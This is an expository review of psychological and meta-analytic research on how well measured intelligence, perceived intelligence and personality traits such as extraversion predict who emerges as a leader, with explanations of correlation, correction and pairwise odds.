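# Intelligence and personality as predictors of who becomes a leader: the meta-analytic evidence and what it implies about power

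## What it means to emerge as a leader, and how studies measure it

Leadership emergence is the process by which other people come to see, choose or treat someone as a leader. Psychologists have studied it for most of a century, mainly by testing people and then watching which of them take charge of a group. Intelligence test scores predict who emerges only weakly, even though people often mention intelligence when describing a good leader. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, pooled the available studies and found the link between the two "considerably lower than previously thought". The University of Florida's press release on their work was titled *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004).

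The finding is relevant to a wider dispute over whether greater intelligence, in people or in AI systems, brings power. Some argue that if intelligence hardly predicts who leads, superior intelligence may not bring much power either. Whether that follows depends on what "intelligence" and "leads" meant in the studies.

### Emergence, effectiveness, role and power

*Emergence of Leadership* (Prüfer, 2019), a doctoral dissertation, defines emergence in the usual way, as the degree to which others view someone as a leader, typically while knowing little about how well that person performs. Emergence requires a group, since a leader needs followers. *The Emergence of Individual and Collective Leadership in Task Groups* (Paunova, 2015) describes it as a pattern of influence and deference that group members perceive. By that description, several people can emerge as leaders in the same group, each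 to a different degree. Early laboratory studies found groups with two leaders, one who drove the task and another who was the best liked, but most researchers still look for a single leader.

Leadership effectiveness is how well someone who already leads performs. Ideally researchers would judge it by results, such as a department's profits, but Prüfer notes that most studies rely on ratings by the leader's superiors, peers or subordinates. Studies of effectiveness compare leaders of different groups, while studies of emergence compare members of the same group. Axon and Topakas (2017) point out in *Beyond personality* that a person may have the qualities needed to lead well but lack those needed to become a leader. Popular accounts often blur the difference. For example, the University of Florida headline is about picking leaders, which is emergence, but the text beneath it describes a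 search for studies of leadership effectiveness.

Role occupancy means holding a formal leadership position, such as manager, chief executive or elected official. Axon and Topakas also count this as a kind of emergence, because they reason that an employee who wins a promotion and a team member whom colleagues start to follow have both struck somebody as leaderlike. That is fair for many promotions. But the people who choose a leader may be outside the group, as the textbook publisher Lumen Learning notes of "designated leaders", and they may appoint someone the group would never have followed by choice. Other positions are filled by seniority or held by the firm's founder.

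Power is the capacity to get what one wants, including through other people and against their wishes. It is distinct from the other concepts here, and in some cases it differs from them greatly.

An heir who inherits a throne gains a role and perhaps enormous power, but nobody picked the heir over a rival. The heir has emerged as a leader in a loose sense, because the subjects treat their new monarch as one. However, they would have deferred to any eldest child under the rule of succession, so the case doesn't show which traits make people follow someone.

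An adviser can have no title even though everyone obeys them. A researcher who counts office-holders will miss this person. One who asks the people in the room who leads will probably find a high degree of emergence, while one who asks the public will find none, because the public has never heard of the adviser. An elected figurehead, by contrast, emerged as a leader and holds a role because voters chose them, but other people make the decisions.

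Even within small groups, influence and the perception of leadership are separate. Paunova contrasts two accounts of how they relate. In one, members earn recognition as leaders by doing useful work for the group. In the other, the group ascribes leadership to some members early on, because of features such as height, sex or age, and those members then contribute more as a result. A study that measures perception only once, at the end of a session, cannot distinguish between these accounts.

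### Inside a leaderless group discussion

Much of the evidence on emergence comes from one procedure, the leaderless group discussion, which employers and armed forces also use to assess candidates. Ensari, Riggio and colleagues (2011) report in *Who emerges as a leader?* that it had been in use for more than sixty years. In the standard form, which Thornton, Rupp and Mueller-Hanson describe in *Leaderless Group Discussions*, four to six people have a fixed time to solve a problem or reach a decision, with nobody in charge. They usually share a goal, but in a more competitive version each participant has a separate one, such as winning the biggest raise for a subordinate.

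In *Leader emergence*, for example, Brunell and colleagues (2008) tested experimentally whether narcissists tend to become leaders. Psychology students filled in personality questionnaires and then formed groups of four. Each student imagined that the group had saved 15 items from a shipwreck, and ranked them alone by their importance for survival. The four then compared their lists and agreed on a common one. This second stage gives members a chance to lead, because somebody has to propose an order, settle disagreements and keep the discussion moving.

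When the discussion ended, the students answered six questions about every member of the group, including themselves. One was whether that member had taken on a leadership role, rated from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Brunell and colleagues averaged the other three members' ratings of each person, so someone whose groupmates gave average marks of 6, 5 and 4 would get an emergence score of 5. They kept the self-ratings separate, and also asked how much each student had wanted to lead. Students with higher narcissism scores had higher emergence scores.

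Other studies identify the leader differently. Members may each nominate one person or hold a vote. Both methods produce a clear winner but lose information about who came close. Trained observers can rate the members instead, as experts did when Brunell and colleagues repeated their work with a group of executives. Questionnaires to members remain the most common method, according to Prüfer. Researchers can also record behavior during the session, such as how long each person speaks. *Testing the Babble Hypothesis* (MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues, 2020) examined speaking time alongside intelligence, personality and gender as a predictor of emergence. Outside the laboratory, studies have used peer ratings in officer training, military rank and election results, which come close to measuring role occupancy.

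Ratings can mislead because group members who believe that leaders are confident and talkative may give high marks to a confident, talkative person whom nobody followed. Prüfer tried to avoid this problem by measuring only behaviour, and split emergence into taking the initiative and succeeding in drawing followers. Her first study put 392 students into groups of four to make estimates, such as a person's height. In the second, 380 students worked on wilderness problems, such as how to cross a river. Extraverted students took the initiative more often but were no more successful when they did, whereas general intelligence predicted both initiative and success. The participants were all students in groups formed for the studies, so it would be rash to rely heavily on these results, but they show that the ranking of traits can depend on which part of emergence a researcher measures.

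Some measures are much weaker than a groupmate's rating. Axon and Topakas asked 116 managers at a British insurance company to imagine a team without a leader and say how often they would take the lead. The answers show only how the managers see themselves, although emergence is by definition a matter of other people's opinions.

A single session among strangers captures first impressions, but these may persist even after a group learns who is competent. Paunova cites a simulation of thousands of small groups in which an initial judgement came before any member had shown competence. Members then gained status for competence alone over nineteen further rounds, yet the hierarchy still reflected the first judgement. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but if real groups behave at all similarly, we can learn more about lasting groups from brief discussions than their length would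 suggest.

### Scoring the person

An intelligence test contains problems in areas such as vocabulary, number series and abstract patterns. People who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the others, and the overall score estimates what psychologists call general mental ability. This score is the person's measured intelligence. Perceived intelligence is how intelligent other people judge the person to be, and the two can differ widely. According to the University of Florida, nearly 95 percent of the measures that Judge and colleagues collected were written tests. The rest recorded how smart people thought a leader was.

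Most researchers measure personality with questionnaires built around the Big Five: extraversion, conscientiousness, openness, agreeableness and neuroticism. Some report neuroticism in reverse, as emotional stability. Dominance, the tendency to assert oneself and take charge, usually counts as part of extraversion. It is uncomfortably close to the outcome the studies try to predict, since taking charge of a group is much of what raters look for in a leader.

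### Correlation, meta-analysis and correction

Researchers use the standard deviation as a common scale for comparing intelligence scores with leadership ratings. It measures how widely scores spread around their average. Young American men average 69.7 inches in height with a standard deviation of 2.8, so about two thirds of them are between 66.9 and 72.5 inches tall. Intelligence tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Someone who scores 115 and a young American man who is 72.5 inches tall are therefore both one standard deviation above average.

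A correlation, written r, shows how closely two such measures go together. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) explain the calculation in *Common language effect size for correlations*. Researchers express each person's two scores in standard deviations from the average, multiply them, and take the mean of the products over everybody. A person one standard deviation above average on both measures adds +1, as does a person one below on both. Someone high on one and low on the other lowers the mean. The result lies between −1 and 1, with 0 for no linear relationship. Liu and colleagues concede that r is hard to grasp because an average of products corresponds to nothing anyone can see or feel. In two of their examples, the heights of fathers and sons correlate at .40 in Karl Pearson's data from 1896, and scores on the American military's entrance test correlate at .767 with scores on a college admissions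 test.

A single study gives only a rough estimate. If the true correlation is .20, most studies of 100 people will, by chance, report something between 0 and .40. A meta-analysis averages the correlations from every study researchers can find on a question, usually giving more weight to larger samples. *Effect Sizes and Artifacts*, an open textbook chapter, explains that correlations are comparable across studies because they have no units. Ensari and colleagues combined 45 studies of leaderless discussions, which gave 196 separate results because most studies measured several traits. Pooling 45 studies of 100 people each would reduce the margin of error from about .20 to about .03. Pooling reduces only chance error, so if every study asked the wrong question or measured emergence in the same flawed way, the average will have the same problem.

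The observed correlation is the average of the correlations the studies found. Many meta-analyses also report a corrected correlation, which estimates what the studies would have found under better conditions. One reason for correcting is measurement error, as when a tired student scores below their ability or groupmates disagree about who led. Such errors usually make any real relationship look weaker than it is.

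Range restriction is another reason. The insurance managers whom Axon and Topakas surveyed had all passed an assessment centre with an interview, psychometric tests and group exercises, so the people who did badly there are missing from the data. The managers therefore differ less than the general population on whatever the tests selected for, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Similarly, a study of students at a selective university provides little evidence about the effect of intelligence across its full range.

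Corrected figures are normally larger than observed ones. An employer predicting ratings from actual test scores should use the observed figure. The corrected figure is more useful for estimating how strongly intelligence itself is related to leadership, provided the assumptions behind the correction hold.

### From a correlation to odds

There is a way to put a correlation into words that needs no statistics. Pick two people at random and ask how likely it is that the one with the higher test score also ranks higher on leadership. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, derived the answer, which one can call the pairwise odds:

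1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula assumes that intelligence and leadership scores jointly follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Subtracting one person's scores from another's gives two differences, one in intelligence and one in leadership, which can be plotted as a point on a graph. The pair fits the expected pattern if both differences are positive or both are negative. With no correlation, the points from many pairs form a round cloud, and half of them fall in the two quadrants that fit the pattern. A positive correlation stretches the cloud towards those quadrants. Squeezing the cloud back into a circle widens the angle of each of these quadrants from 90 degrees to 90 degrees plus the arcsine of the correlation, r. Because a round cloud spreads its points evenly in all directions, the share of pairs that fit equals the share of the full circle that the two widened angles take up.

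For r = .31, the arcsine is about 18 degrees. Two angles of 108 degrees (90 + 18) make 216 out of 360, or 60 percent. The table adds two more correlations. The pooled results are roughly .19 for measured intelligence, .31 for extraversion and .60 for perceived intelligence.

| r | Pairwise odds | r squared |
|---|---|---|
| .19 | 56% | .04 |
| .31 | 60% | .10 |
| .60 | 70% | .36 |

At r = .19, the higher scorer has a small edge over the 50 percent expected by chance and comes out behind in 44 pairs out of 100. *CL*, a teaching handout by the statistician Karl Wuensch at East Carolina University, applies the formula to Pearson's heights. If Joe is taller than Sam, the chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son is 63 percent. Liu and colleagues show that this is also the chance that a man of above-average height has a son of above-average height.

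When a test is used to select leaders, the gain is proportional to its correlation with leadership, r, and not to r squared. The last column of the table shows why many people dismiss such results. Researchers often square a correlation to get the share of variance that one measure "explains", which correctly turns .19 into less than 4 percent but doesn't measure the gain from selection. Suppose a company selects the top tenth of its staff on a test that correlates at .31 with leadership. These people will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the test, and .31 times that, or about .54, on leadership. If the company had known everyone's leadership standing in advance, it could have selected people who averaged 1.75 on leadership. The test therefore achieves 31 percent of the possible gain, while r squared would suggest 10 percent. Similarly, going from .19 to .60 multiplies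 r squared by ten but only triples the gain.

Pairwise odds compare two people picked at random, but leadership often goes to one person out of many. Liu and colleagues generalise the method to other cut-offs, using the two American tests as their example. A school-leaver who scores above 22 on the college admissions test, slightly over the national average, has an 83 percent chance of landing in the top half on the military test and a 43 percent chance of landing in the top fifth. Without the score, those chances would be 50 and 20 percent, so the same correlation less than doubles the first and more than doubles the second. The formula also assumes normal distributions. Averaged ratings on a seven-point scale may come close to a bell curve, but a person either holds an office or does not, so for office-holding the formula gives at best a rough estimate.

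## How research on leader traits was abandoned and revived

In a trait explanation of leadership, people become leaders because of lasting characteristics that they carry from group to group. *Predictors of leadership* (Antonakis, 2009) defines a trait as a psychological or biological characteristic that is measurable, differs between people, stays fairly stable over time and across situations, and predicts what people do. Intelligence and extraversion both fit this definition. In a situational explanation, people become leaders because of circumstances, such as the task and the other members of the group, so a student who leads a debating team might attract no followers on a mountain hike. Contingency theories combine the two, holding that a trait helps people lead in some situations but not in others.

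Psychologists mostly explained leadership by leaders' traits until the late 1940s. They then emphasised situations for about thirty years and returned to traits in the 1980s. Much of the evidence behind their return came from analysing old data with new methods.

### The early search

Francis Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that great leaders inherit their abilities. Systematic testing began around the First World War, when the American army started to use intelligence tests. *Leadership in Applied Psychology*, by Lord, Day and colleagues, describes mixed early results. In a 1920 study by Kohs and Irle, professors at Reed College rated the intelligence and leadership of students entering the military. The two ratings correlated at .52, perhaps partly because a professor who thought well of a student gave high marks for both. Intelligence was also linked to military rank, but less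 strongly among officers who served longer. In 1924 Bingham and Davis concluded from a project on business success that intelligence above a certain minimum matters less than several personality traits.

The list of supposed leader traits soon became unwieldy. Bird collected 79 of them in 1940 from only about 20 studies. A year later Murphy declared that "leadership does not reside in a person". In 1947 Jenkins reviewed mainly military research and found no trait or group of traits that set leaders apart.

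### What Stogdill and Mann found

In 1948, Ralph Stogdill of Ohio State University published the most influential of these reviews, which covered more than 124 studies from 1904 to 1947. According to *Research on Leadership Traits*, a teaching page from Tallinn University, he found that leaders differed from other group members in intelligence, alertness, insight, responsibility, initiative, persistence, self-confidence and sociability. He also saw a limit to the value of intelligence, which depended on the group's average intelligence.

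Most later readers remembered Stogdill's statement that people who lead in one situation "may not necessarily be leaders in other situations". Zaccaro (2007), in *Trait-Based Perspectives of Leadership*, points out that Stogdill went on in the same paragraph to ask whether leadership is therefore haphazard and unpredictable, and answered "Not at all". Stogdill explained that the studies that best supported the situational view also gave the best evidence that people persist in leading or not leading. Zaccaro had never seen anyone cite those sentences.

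In 1959, Richard Mann reviewed more than 1,400 findings on personality and leadership in small groups. He put less weight on the situation than Stogdill had. Another page from Tallinn, *Leadership Attributes*, lists the traits he found to be strong in leaders: intelligence, masculinity, adjustment (roughly, emotional stability), dominance, extraversion and conservatism. Mann thought that a number of links between personality and leadership status "appear to be well established".

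Textbooks nevertheless cited both reviews as refuting the trait view. As late as 1987, Baron and Byrne told students that "leaders do not differ from followers in clear and easily recognized ways". Other authors thought the reviews were about how well leaders perform, although Stogdill and Mann had examined who emerges as a leader. Lord, De Vader and Alliger, whose 1986 paper did much to revive the trait view, traced this confusion to the word "performance" in Mann's title, *A Review of the Relationships Between Personality and Performance in Small Groups*. Mann had studied leadership status, measured by ratings from peers and observers or by the group's own nominations.

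Fashion also drew researchers away from traits. Many of the social psychologists who entered the field in the 1930s and 1940s followed Kurt Lewin, who taught that behaviour comes from both the person and the environment, but in practice they stressed the environment. Researchers at Ohio State began to study leaders' behaviour instead of their traits, mostly by asking followers to describe it. Zaccaro believes the evidence never justified so complete a shift, because the correlations in the old studies were unimpressive but not negligible. He has spent much of his career defending the trait approach, so he isn't neutral, but the passages he quotes from Stogdill and Mann support him.

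Some industrial psychologists kept studying traits throughout this period. Bray, Campbell and Grant reported in 1974 that managers' intelligence, interpersonal skills and motivation to achieve were linked to the positions they held twenty years later. But Zaccaro concedes that this research mostly lacked a theory of why a given trait should matter, which limited its influence.

### Why counting significant studies misleads

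Reviewers in 1948 and 1959 did not have meta-analysis. They could list which studies had found a link and which had not, but this method is very unreliable when studies are small.

Researchers usually call a correlation statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero in fewer than 5 percent of samples. In a study of 40 people, the threshold is about .31. If the true correlation between a trait and leader emergence is .20, only about 23 percent of such studies will find a correlation above .31. The other 77 percent will find no significant relationship, even though one exists in every population sampled.

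If all of Stogdill's 124 studies had been of this kind, only about 29 would have detected the effect. A reviewer who tallied the results would probably conclude that the trait does not matter. Averaging the same 124 correlations would give an estimate close to .20. A single study would need about 190 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

Counting significant results can also create the appearance of situational effects. Suppose a trait's true correlation with leadership is .20 among both students and army cadets. If one study tests 40 students and another tests 40 cadets, there is a 36 percent chance that exactly one of them will find a significant correlation, and the trait will seem to matter only in that setting. Such disagreements were common in the old literature, but with small samples they prove neither that situations matter nor that they are irrelevant.

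### Following people from group to group

A more direct way to test Stogdill's remark is to move the same people through several groups and see whether the same ones keep emerging as leaders. Psychologists call this a rotation design. After each session, members rate one another's leadership, as in an ordinary leaderless group discussion, and the researcher reshuffles the groups.

A good rotation design changes both the group's members and its task. Someone skilled at the task may lead every time if only the members change, and the group may keep deferring to whoever made a good first impression if only the task changes. Zaccaro reports that the early rotation studies changed only one of these, except for Barnlund's 1962 study, which changed both. Barnlund concluded that leadership depended on the situation and not on individual traits.

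Kenny and Zaccaro reanalysed Barnlund's data in 1983 with better statistical models and came to the opposite conclusion. Their analysis splits each person's rating in a session into two parts: their general level across all groups and their departure from that level in that group. Someone who scores 6, 5 and 6 in three groups has a high general level and small departures, while someone who scores 6, 2 and 4 has a lower level and larger departures. The analysis then estimates the share of the total variance (the standard deviation squared) that comes from differences in people's general levels. This share would be 100 percent if each person led to the same degree in every group, and zero if every reshuffle produced a hierarchy unrelated to the last.

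Kenny and Zaccaro estimated that between 49 and 82 percent of the variance in leader emergence came from differences between people that held across groups. In this simple model, that share equals the correlation between a person's ratings in two different groups. If the correlation is .49, whichever of two people emerges more strongly as a leader in one group will also do so in another about 66 percent of the time. If it is .82, the figure is 81 percent. Zaccaro, Foti and Kenny ran a new rotation study in 1991 and put the share at 59 percent.

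These estimates contradict the claim that leadership is purely situational, but they range widely, from 49 to 82 percent, and rest on one data set. More varied situations would probably lower the share, and more varied people would raise it. Volunteers who spend an hour on one set task and then an hour on another face much less varied situations than people who move between a hospital, a football club and a town council.

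Park, Arvey and Tong (2011) reported a much lower estimate in *The generalizability of leadership across activity domains and time periods*. They examined the leadership activities of 572 women across different domains and times, and attributed about 20 percent of the variance to the individual. This figure does not directly contradict the laboratory results, because taking on leadership activities also requires an opening and the time to fill it, whereas anyone in a leaderless discussion can speak up. However, 20 percent may be the better guide for predicting who holds leading roles over a lifetime.

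Rotation designs show that something about a person persists from group to group, but they do not identify it. It could be intelligence or assertiveness, but it could equally be height or a competent-looking face, since strangers in every new group will see the same body and may react to it in the same way. Antonakis cites research that finds a strong genetic influence on both emergence and role occupancy, but genes affect appearance as well as ability, so this doesn't settle the question.

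Zaccaro reconciles some of the old disagreement by separating what a leader has to do, which may depend largely on the situation, from who does it, which depends largely on traits. The same person may lead both in an emergency and in a planning meeting, giving orders in the first and listening patiently in the second.

### The 1986 meta-analysis

Lord, De Vader and Alliger reanalyzed Mann's evidence using meta-analysis, a method he had lacked. They pooled the correlations between leadership and the traits Mann had reviewed, corrected them for flaws in the data, and checked how much the results really differed from study to study.

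The average of 18 correlations between intelligence and leadership was .37 as observed and .50 after correction. The more intelligent of two people would also rank higher on leadership 62 percent of the time by the observed figure and 67 percent by the corrected one. The correction implies that poor measurement and similar problems had hidden about a quarter of the true correlation. Eighteen correlations are not many, and Judge, Colbert and Ilies later pooled a larger body of studies and got a much lower figure.

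Dominance and masculinity-femininity were also significantly related to leadership. Questionnaires of the time treated masculinity and femininity as opposite ends of one scale, and people nearer the masculine end were more likely to be seen as leaders. Schein showed in 1973 that people's idea of an effective middle manager resembled their idea of men in general more than their idea of women, so raters may have seen these people as leaders because they fit expectations, whether or not they contributed more.

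Lord, De Vader and Alliger had expected such results because theories of social perception implied that certain traits should strongly affect whether others see a person as a leader. They insisted that their findings were about these perceptions, not performance.

Lord, De Vader and Alliger also challenged the contingency theories. Studies of the same trait had produced quite different correlations, and earlier reviewers had concluded that traits matter in some situations and not in others. Lord, De Vader and Alliger estimated how much the correlations would differ because of small samples and other problems of method, and found that these problems accounted for most of the variation. They suggested that contingency theories of leadership perception might be unnecessary. This suggestion goes somewhat too far for intelligence, because with only 18 correlations it is difficult to distinguish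 a real but moderate effect of the situation from chance.

The paper helped make research on leader traits respectable again. Meta-analyses of other characteristics followed, including one on the Big Five in 2002. By 2009 Antonakis was complaining that researchers were announcing new leader traits too readily, without checking whether these predicted anything beyond intelligence and the established personality traits.

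### What the measured traits leave unexplained

The revival left a gap between two bodies of evidence. If Kenny and Zaccaro are right, a perfect measure of whatever makes the same people emerge as leaders in different groups would correlate with emergence in any one group at between .70 and .91, the square roots of 49 and 82 percent. The pooled correlations for actual measures are far lower, at roughly .19 for measured intelligence and .31 for extraversion. Even the observed correlation of .37 from 1986 would be only about half of what a perfect measure could achieve.

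The gap would be smaller if the true share were nearer to the 20 percent that Park and colleagues found, since a perfect measure would then reach a correlation of only about .45. Imperfect tests also account for some of the gap. But if the laboratory estimates are even roughly correct, intelligence scores explain less than half of what makes a person repeatedly emerge as a leader.

Zaccaro suspects that researchers have looked at traits too much in isolation. In one study he cites, he and others tested military officers for social intelligence, tolerance of ambiguity and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). Officers who were high on all three did better in a three-day decision-making exercise, while those who lacked one or two did no better than those who lacked all three. The study measured performance, so it cannot show that emergence works the same way, but it illustrates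 how a trait might matter a good deal in combination with others and still have a modest correlation by itself. Zaccaro also proposes that some people lead in many settings because they adapt to each one. A questionnaire about someone's usual behavior could easily miss that ability.

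## Measured intelligence as a predictor of who leads

Intelligence is an obvious possible reason why the same people lead in one group after another. The best estimate of how much it matters comes from Judge and colleagues (2004). They searched for studies that correlated a measure of intelligence with a measure of leadership, and found 151 separate samples in 96 sources, with 40,652 people in total.

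The University of Florida described these as 151 published studies, but one source could supply several samples, and 57 samples came from unpublished work. Including unpublished work is a strength because studies that find no relationship are harder to publish, so a meta-analysis of journal articles alone tends to overstate a relationship.

### What the 2004 meta-analysis found

Across all the samples, the observed correlation between intelligence and leadership was .17. Correcting for measurement error raised it to .21, and also correcting for range restriction raised it to .27. More than a third of the final figure therefore comes from corrections, and researchers disagree about whether these are right.

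None of these three numbers shows how well intelligence predicts who becomes a leader, because they mix studies of emergence with studies of effectiveness. They also include a few samples in which people judged a leader's intelligence instead of testing it. Judge and colleagues reported separate results for intelligence tests:

| What the test scores predicted | Samples | Observed r | Corrected r | Pairwise odds (observed) |
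|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership emergence | 65 | .19 | .25 | 56% |
| Effectiveness, as rated by others | 64 | .15 | .17 | 55% |
| Effectiveness, by the group's results | 14 | .25 | .33 | 58% |

The correlation between intelligence and leader emergence, shown in the top row, is .19. People who score 115 on an intelligence test will therefore be, on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation above the mean on emergence, equivalent to a score of 103 on the intelligence scale. In a group of four, the member with the highest test score would rank first on leadership about 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. With the corrected correlation of .25, this rises to about 34 percent, and the higher scorer in a pair would rank higher on leadership 58 percent of the time, so the choice between the two correlations makes little practical difference.

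Groups also seem to do better under more intelligent leaders (bottom row). The correlation is higher than for ratings of the leader, which could mean that intelligence helps a group more than its members notice, but 14 samples are too few to be confident of this.

Citations of the paper sometimes give the wrong number. *Predicting Leadership Status Through Trait Emotional Intelligence and Cognitive Ability* (Zadorozhny, Petrides and colleagues, 2025) gives .65 as the correlation between cognitive ability and leader emergence. That figure is the corrected correlation for perceived intelligence, and it is more than twice the one for test scores.

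### How much the correlation varies

The correlation between intelligence and leadership varies widely between settings. Judge and colleagues reported an 80 percent credibility interval of .05 to .48 around the fully corrected average of .27. A credibility interval describes how much the true correlation differs between settings, so unlike a margin of error, it would stay wide however many studies were added.

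In about a tenth of settings, the true correlation between intelligence and leadership is below .05, so intelligence is almost useless as a predictor. In another tenth it is above .48. At .48, the more intelligent of two people has about a 66 percent chance of ranking higher in leadership. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, roughly one in twenty is negative.

In the larger body of evidence on intelligence, small samples and other statistical artifacts accounted for only 19.3 percent of the variation between samples. The 1986 meta-analysis, by contrast, attributed most of the variation to these artifacts.

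However, differences in the leader's situation don't account for all of the remaining 80 percent or so. The samples also differed in which test they used and in what they counted as leadership. The few samples that used judgements of intelligence had much higher correlations, which probably widened the interval too. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a systematic review from 2023, puts the correlation between intelligence and leadership at around .20 and describes it as relatively stable across studies. The averages are similar from review to review, but the correlations vary considerably among the samples behind them.

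### Why the estimate fell by half

In the 1986 meta-analysis, the correlation between intelligence and leadership was .37 before correction and .50 after. The 2004 figures for intelligence test scores and emergence as a leader are .19 and .25. Both correlations fell by about half, so a change in the method of correction can't be the main reason.

One difference is that the earlier average came from only 18 correlations, but chance alone is unlikely to have doubled the result. If each of the 18 studies tested 100 people, and true correlations vary about as much as Judge and colleagues found, the studies' average would rarely miss the true average by more than .10. The actual gap is .18.

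The earlier authors also defined intelligence more loosely. They accepted school grades, which depend on effort and a teacher's opinion as well as on ability. A pupil who works hard and gets on with adults may earn good marks and also be the one classmates turn to, without being unusually intelligent. The resulting correlation with leadership is real, but it partly reflects diligence or charm.

The 1986 average also combined test scores with perceived intelligence, which is much more strongly linked to emergence. Perceived intelligence could explain the whole difference only if it made up a large share of the data. If the correlations averaged .19 for test scores and .60 for perceived intelligence, 8 of the 18 would have to be for perceived intelligence to produce the overall .37. It seems more likely that all three problems contributed.

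The old literature also contains evidence about adults. According to Prüfer, House and Aditya pointed out in 1997 that a reanalysis of the studies in Stogdill's review had found a substantial relationship between intelligence and leadership after leaving out children and adolescents. Still, 65 samples with actual test scores are much better evidence than 18 correlations with a mixture of measures, so .19 to .25 should replace .50 when the question is about measured intelligence.

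### Stress and directiveness

Cognitive resource theory, which the psychologist Fred Fiedler developed in the 1980s, may explain part of the variation. In this theory, a leader's intelligence improves a group's work when the leader thinks of a good plan and tells the members what to do, and they carry it out. This process can fail at two points. Leaders under stress, for example from a hostile boss, focus on the source of the stress and fall back on habit and experience. Leaders who are not directive may have an excellent plan but don't present it to the group as an instruction.

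The results fit the theory well. Intelligence correlated with leadership at .32 where leaders were under little stress and at −.04 where stress was high. The correlation was .27 among directive leaders and −.08 among leaders who gave little direction. Both negative correlations are close enough to zero to suggest only that intelligence stops helping in those conditions, not that it does harm.

However, each of these four averages comes from eight to twenty samples, and the comparison is between different studies, not between the same leaders on calm and stressful days. The high-stress studies might differ from the others in ways besides stress. For example, if they more often involved soldiers or firefighters whose employers had already screened them for intelligence, range restriction would lower the correlation even if stress had no effect.

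Most of these samples also measured effectiveness, so we should be careful about applying the theory to emergence. A typical leaderless discussion among students is not very stressful, and a member who gives no direction is unlikely to emerge as a leader. If the theory does apply, it implies that intelligence mainly helps people who are willing to tell others what to do.

The setting may matter in other ways too. Bergner (2020), in *Being Smart Is Not Enough*, cites evidence that intelligence predicts leaders' success better in private organisations than in government ones. She also notes that it predicts success less well among leaders than among people in other jobs. These findings are also about performance, but they give further reason not to treat .19 as a constant.

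### Why intelligence might help someone emerge

In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) give three reasons to expect a positive relationship between intelligence and leadership: intelligent people acquire expertise faster, solve problems better and express themselves more clearly. In a group ranking items saved from a shipwreck, for example, an intelligent person is more likely to suggest a sensible order, spot mistakes in someone else's and explain them clearly.

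Prüfer's laboratory studies give some idea of the size of this advantage when researchers record behaviour instead of asking for ratings. In a group of four, each student would take the initiative in 25 percent of trials on average. A student who was one standard deviation more intelligent, relative to the rest of the group, did so in about 28 percent. Extraversion and students' confidence in their own competence at the task each added roughly the same amount. With the other characteristics held constant, the correlation between intelligence and initiative works out at about .14.

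The advantage also varied with the task. In the estimation tasks, each additional standard deviation of intelligence raised the odds of taking the initiative by 16 percent. In the wilderness problems, it raised them by only 8 percent, which was not statistically significant after Prüfer corrected for the number of traits tested. Perhaps students find it easier to recognise a good estimate than a good solution to a wilderness problem, but the studies cannot show whether this is why.

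### Why it might not

There is only weak evidence that intelligent people lack the desire to lead, although someone who enjoys solving hard problems may see running a meeting as a distraction. Bergner describes earlier findings as inconclusive, with several large or long-running studies finding no simple relationship between ability and the intention to lead. In her own study of 231 students, those with higher ability were more likely, two years later, to intend to become business leaders. Badura, Grijalva and colleagues, in *Motivation to lead*, pooled results from 100 studies and found that the motivation to lead partly explains why people with higher cognitive ability are more likely to emerge as leaders. If so, more intelligent people tend to have a stronger wish to lead, which helps them become leaders, though there are surely many individual exceptions.

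A more plausible obstacle is distance from the group, as Stogdill had suspected. In 1985, Dean Simonton turned a similar idea into a set of mathematical models, which Antonakis and colleagues summarise. The simplest assumes that people defer to anyone who is better at solving problems than they are. On Simonton's IQ scale, which has a standard deviation of 16, a person at 100 outscores half the population, a person at 116 outscores 84 percent, and a person at 132 outscores 98 percent. The first 16 points above 100 therefore win over another 34 percent of people, and the next 16 only 14 percent. Even if nobody resented or misunderstood intelligent people, extra intelligence would add less and less influence.

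In Simonton's other models, a very intelligent person may also propose solutions that others find hard to understand, and may explain them in complicated language. Such people can also seem detached, so that members don't see them as one of their own. In 1969 the psychologist Cecil Gibb concluded that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". These problems should matter most when a group wants support and good relations from its leader, and least when it has a difficult technical problem to solve. Antonakis and colleagues found some support for the idea among 379 mid-level leaders, whose ratings for good leadership peaked at an IQ of about 120.

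These obstacles could produce a modest correlation even if intelligence is very useful to a leader. Someone whose ideas would greatly improve a group's decisions may fail to win the others over. The correlation of .19 measures how well intelligence predicts recognition, not how useful intelligence is once a person has influence.

### Evidence since 2004

No later meta-analysis appears to have produced a new pooled correlation between test scores and emergence. Three published in 2011 had other focuses. Ensari and colleagues covered only leaderless discussions and singled out extraversion and authoritarian personality as the most notable predictors. *Great man or great myth* examined 25 individual differences, but only in relation to effectiveness. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) also studied effectiveness and took some of their data from existing meta-analyses, so their work is not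 a fully independent check on the earlier estimates.

The most informative newer evidence is about who holds leadership positions. In *Childhood General Cognitive Ability Predicts Leadership Role Occupancy*, Daly, Egan and O'Reilly (2015) used data on 17,000 working people from two representative groups of Britons followed since childhood. Each additional standard deviation of childhood ability went with a 6.2 percentage point higher probability of holding a leadership position. In one group, 37.3 percent of those who scored one standard deviation above average held such positions, compared with 25.4 percent of those who scored one below. In the other group, the figures were 27.8 and 15.1 percent. The more able children also went on to supervise more employees.

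Dividing the rise in probability per standard deviation of ability by the standard deviation of the yes-or-no outcome gives correlations of roughly .13 and .15, which can be compared with the meta-analysis. A yes-or-no outcome understates the relationship because it treats a shift supervisor and the head of a large company as equal. If holding a position means being above some cut-off on a bell-shaped scale of leadership, the correlations would be about .17 and .22, very close to the figure for emergence.

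This agreement is reassuring because the two kinds of study have different weaknesses. The British children took their tests decades before they had careers, so holding a leadership position cannot have improved their scores. The samples were also representative, so range restriction should be a smaller problem than among students or managers. But educational attainment explained part of the link, so some of the able children may have become managers because employers wanted a degree, not because colleagues were inclined to follow them.

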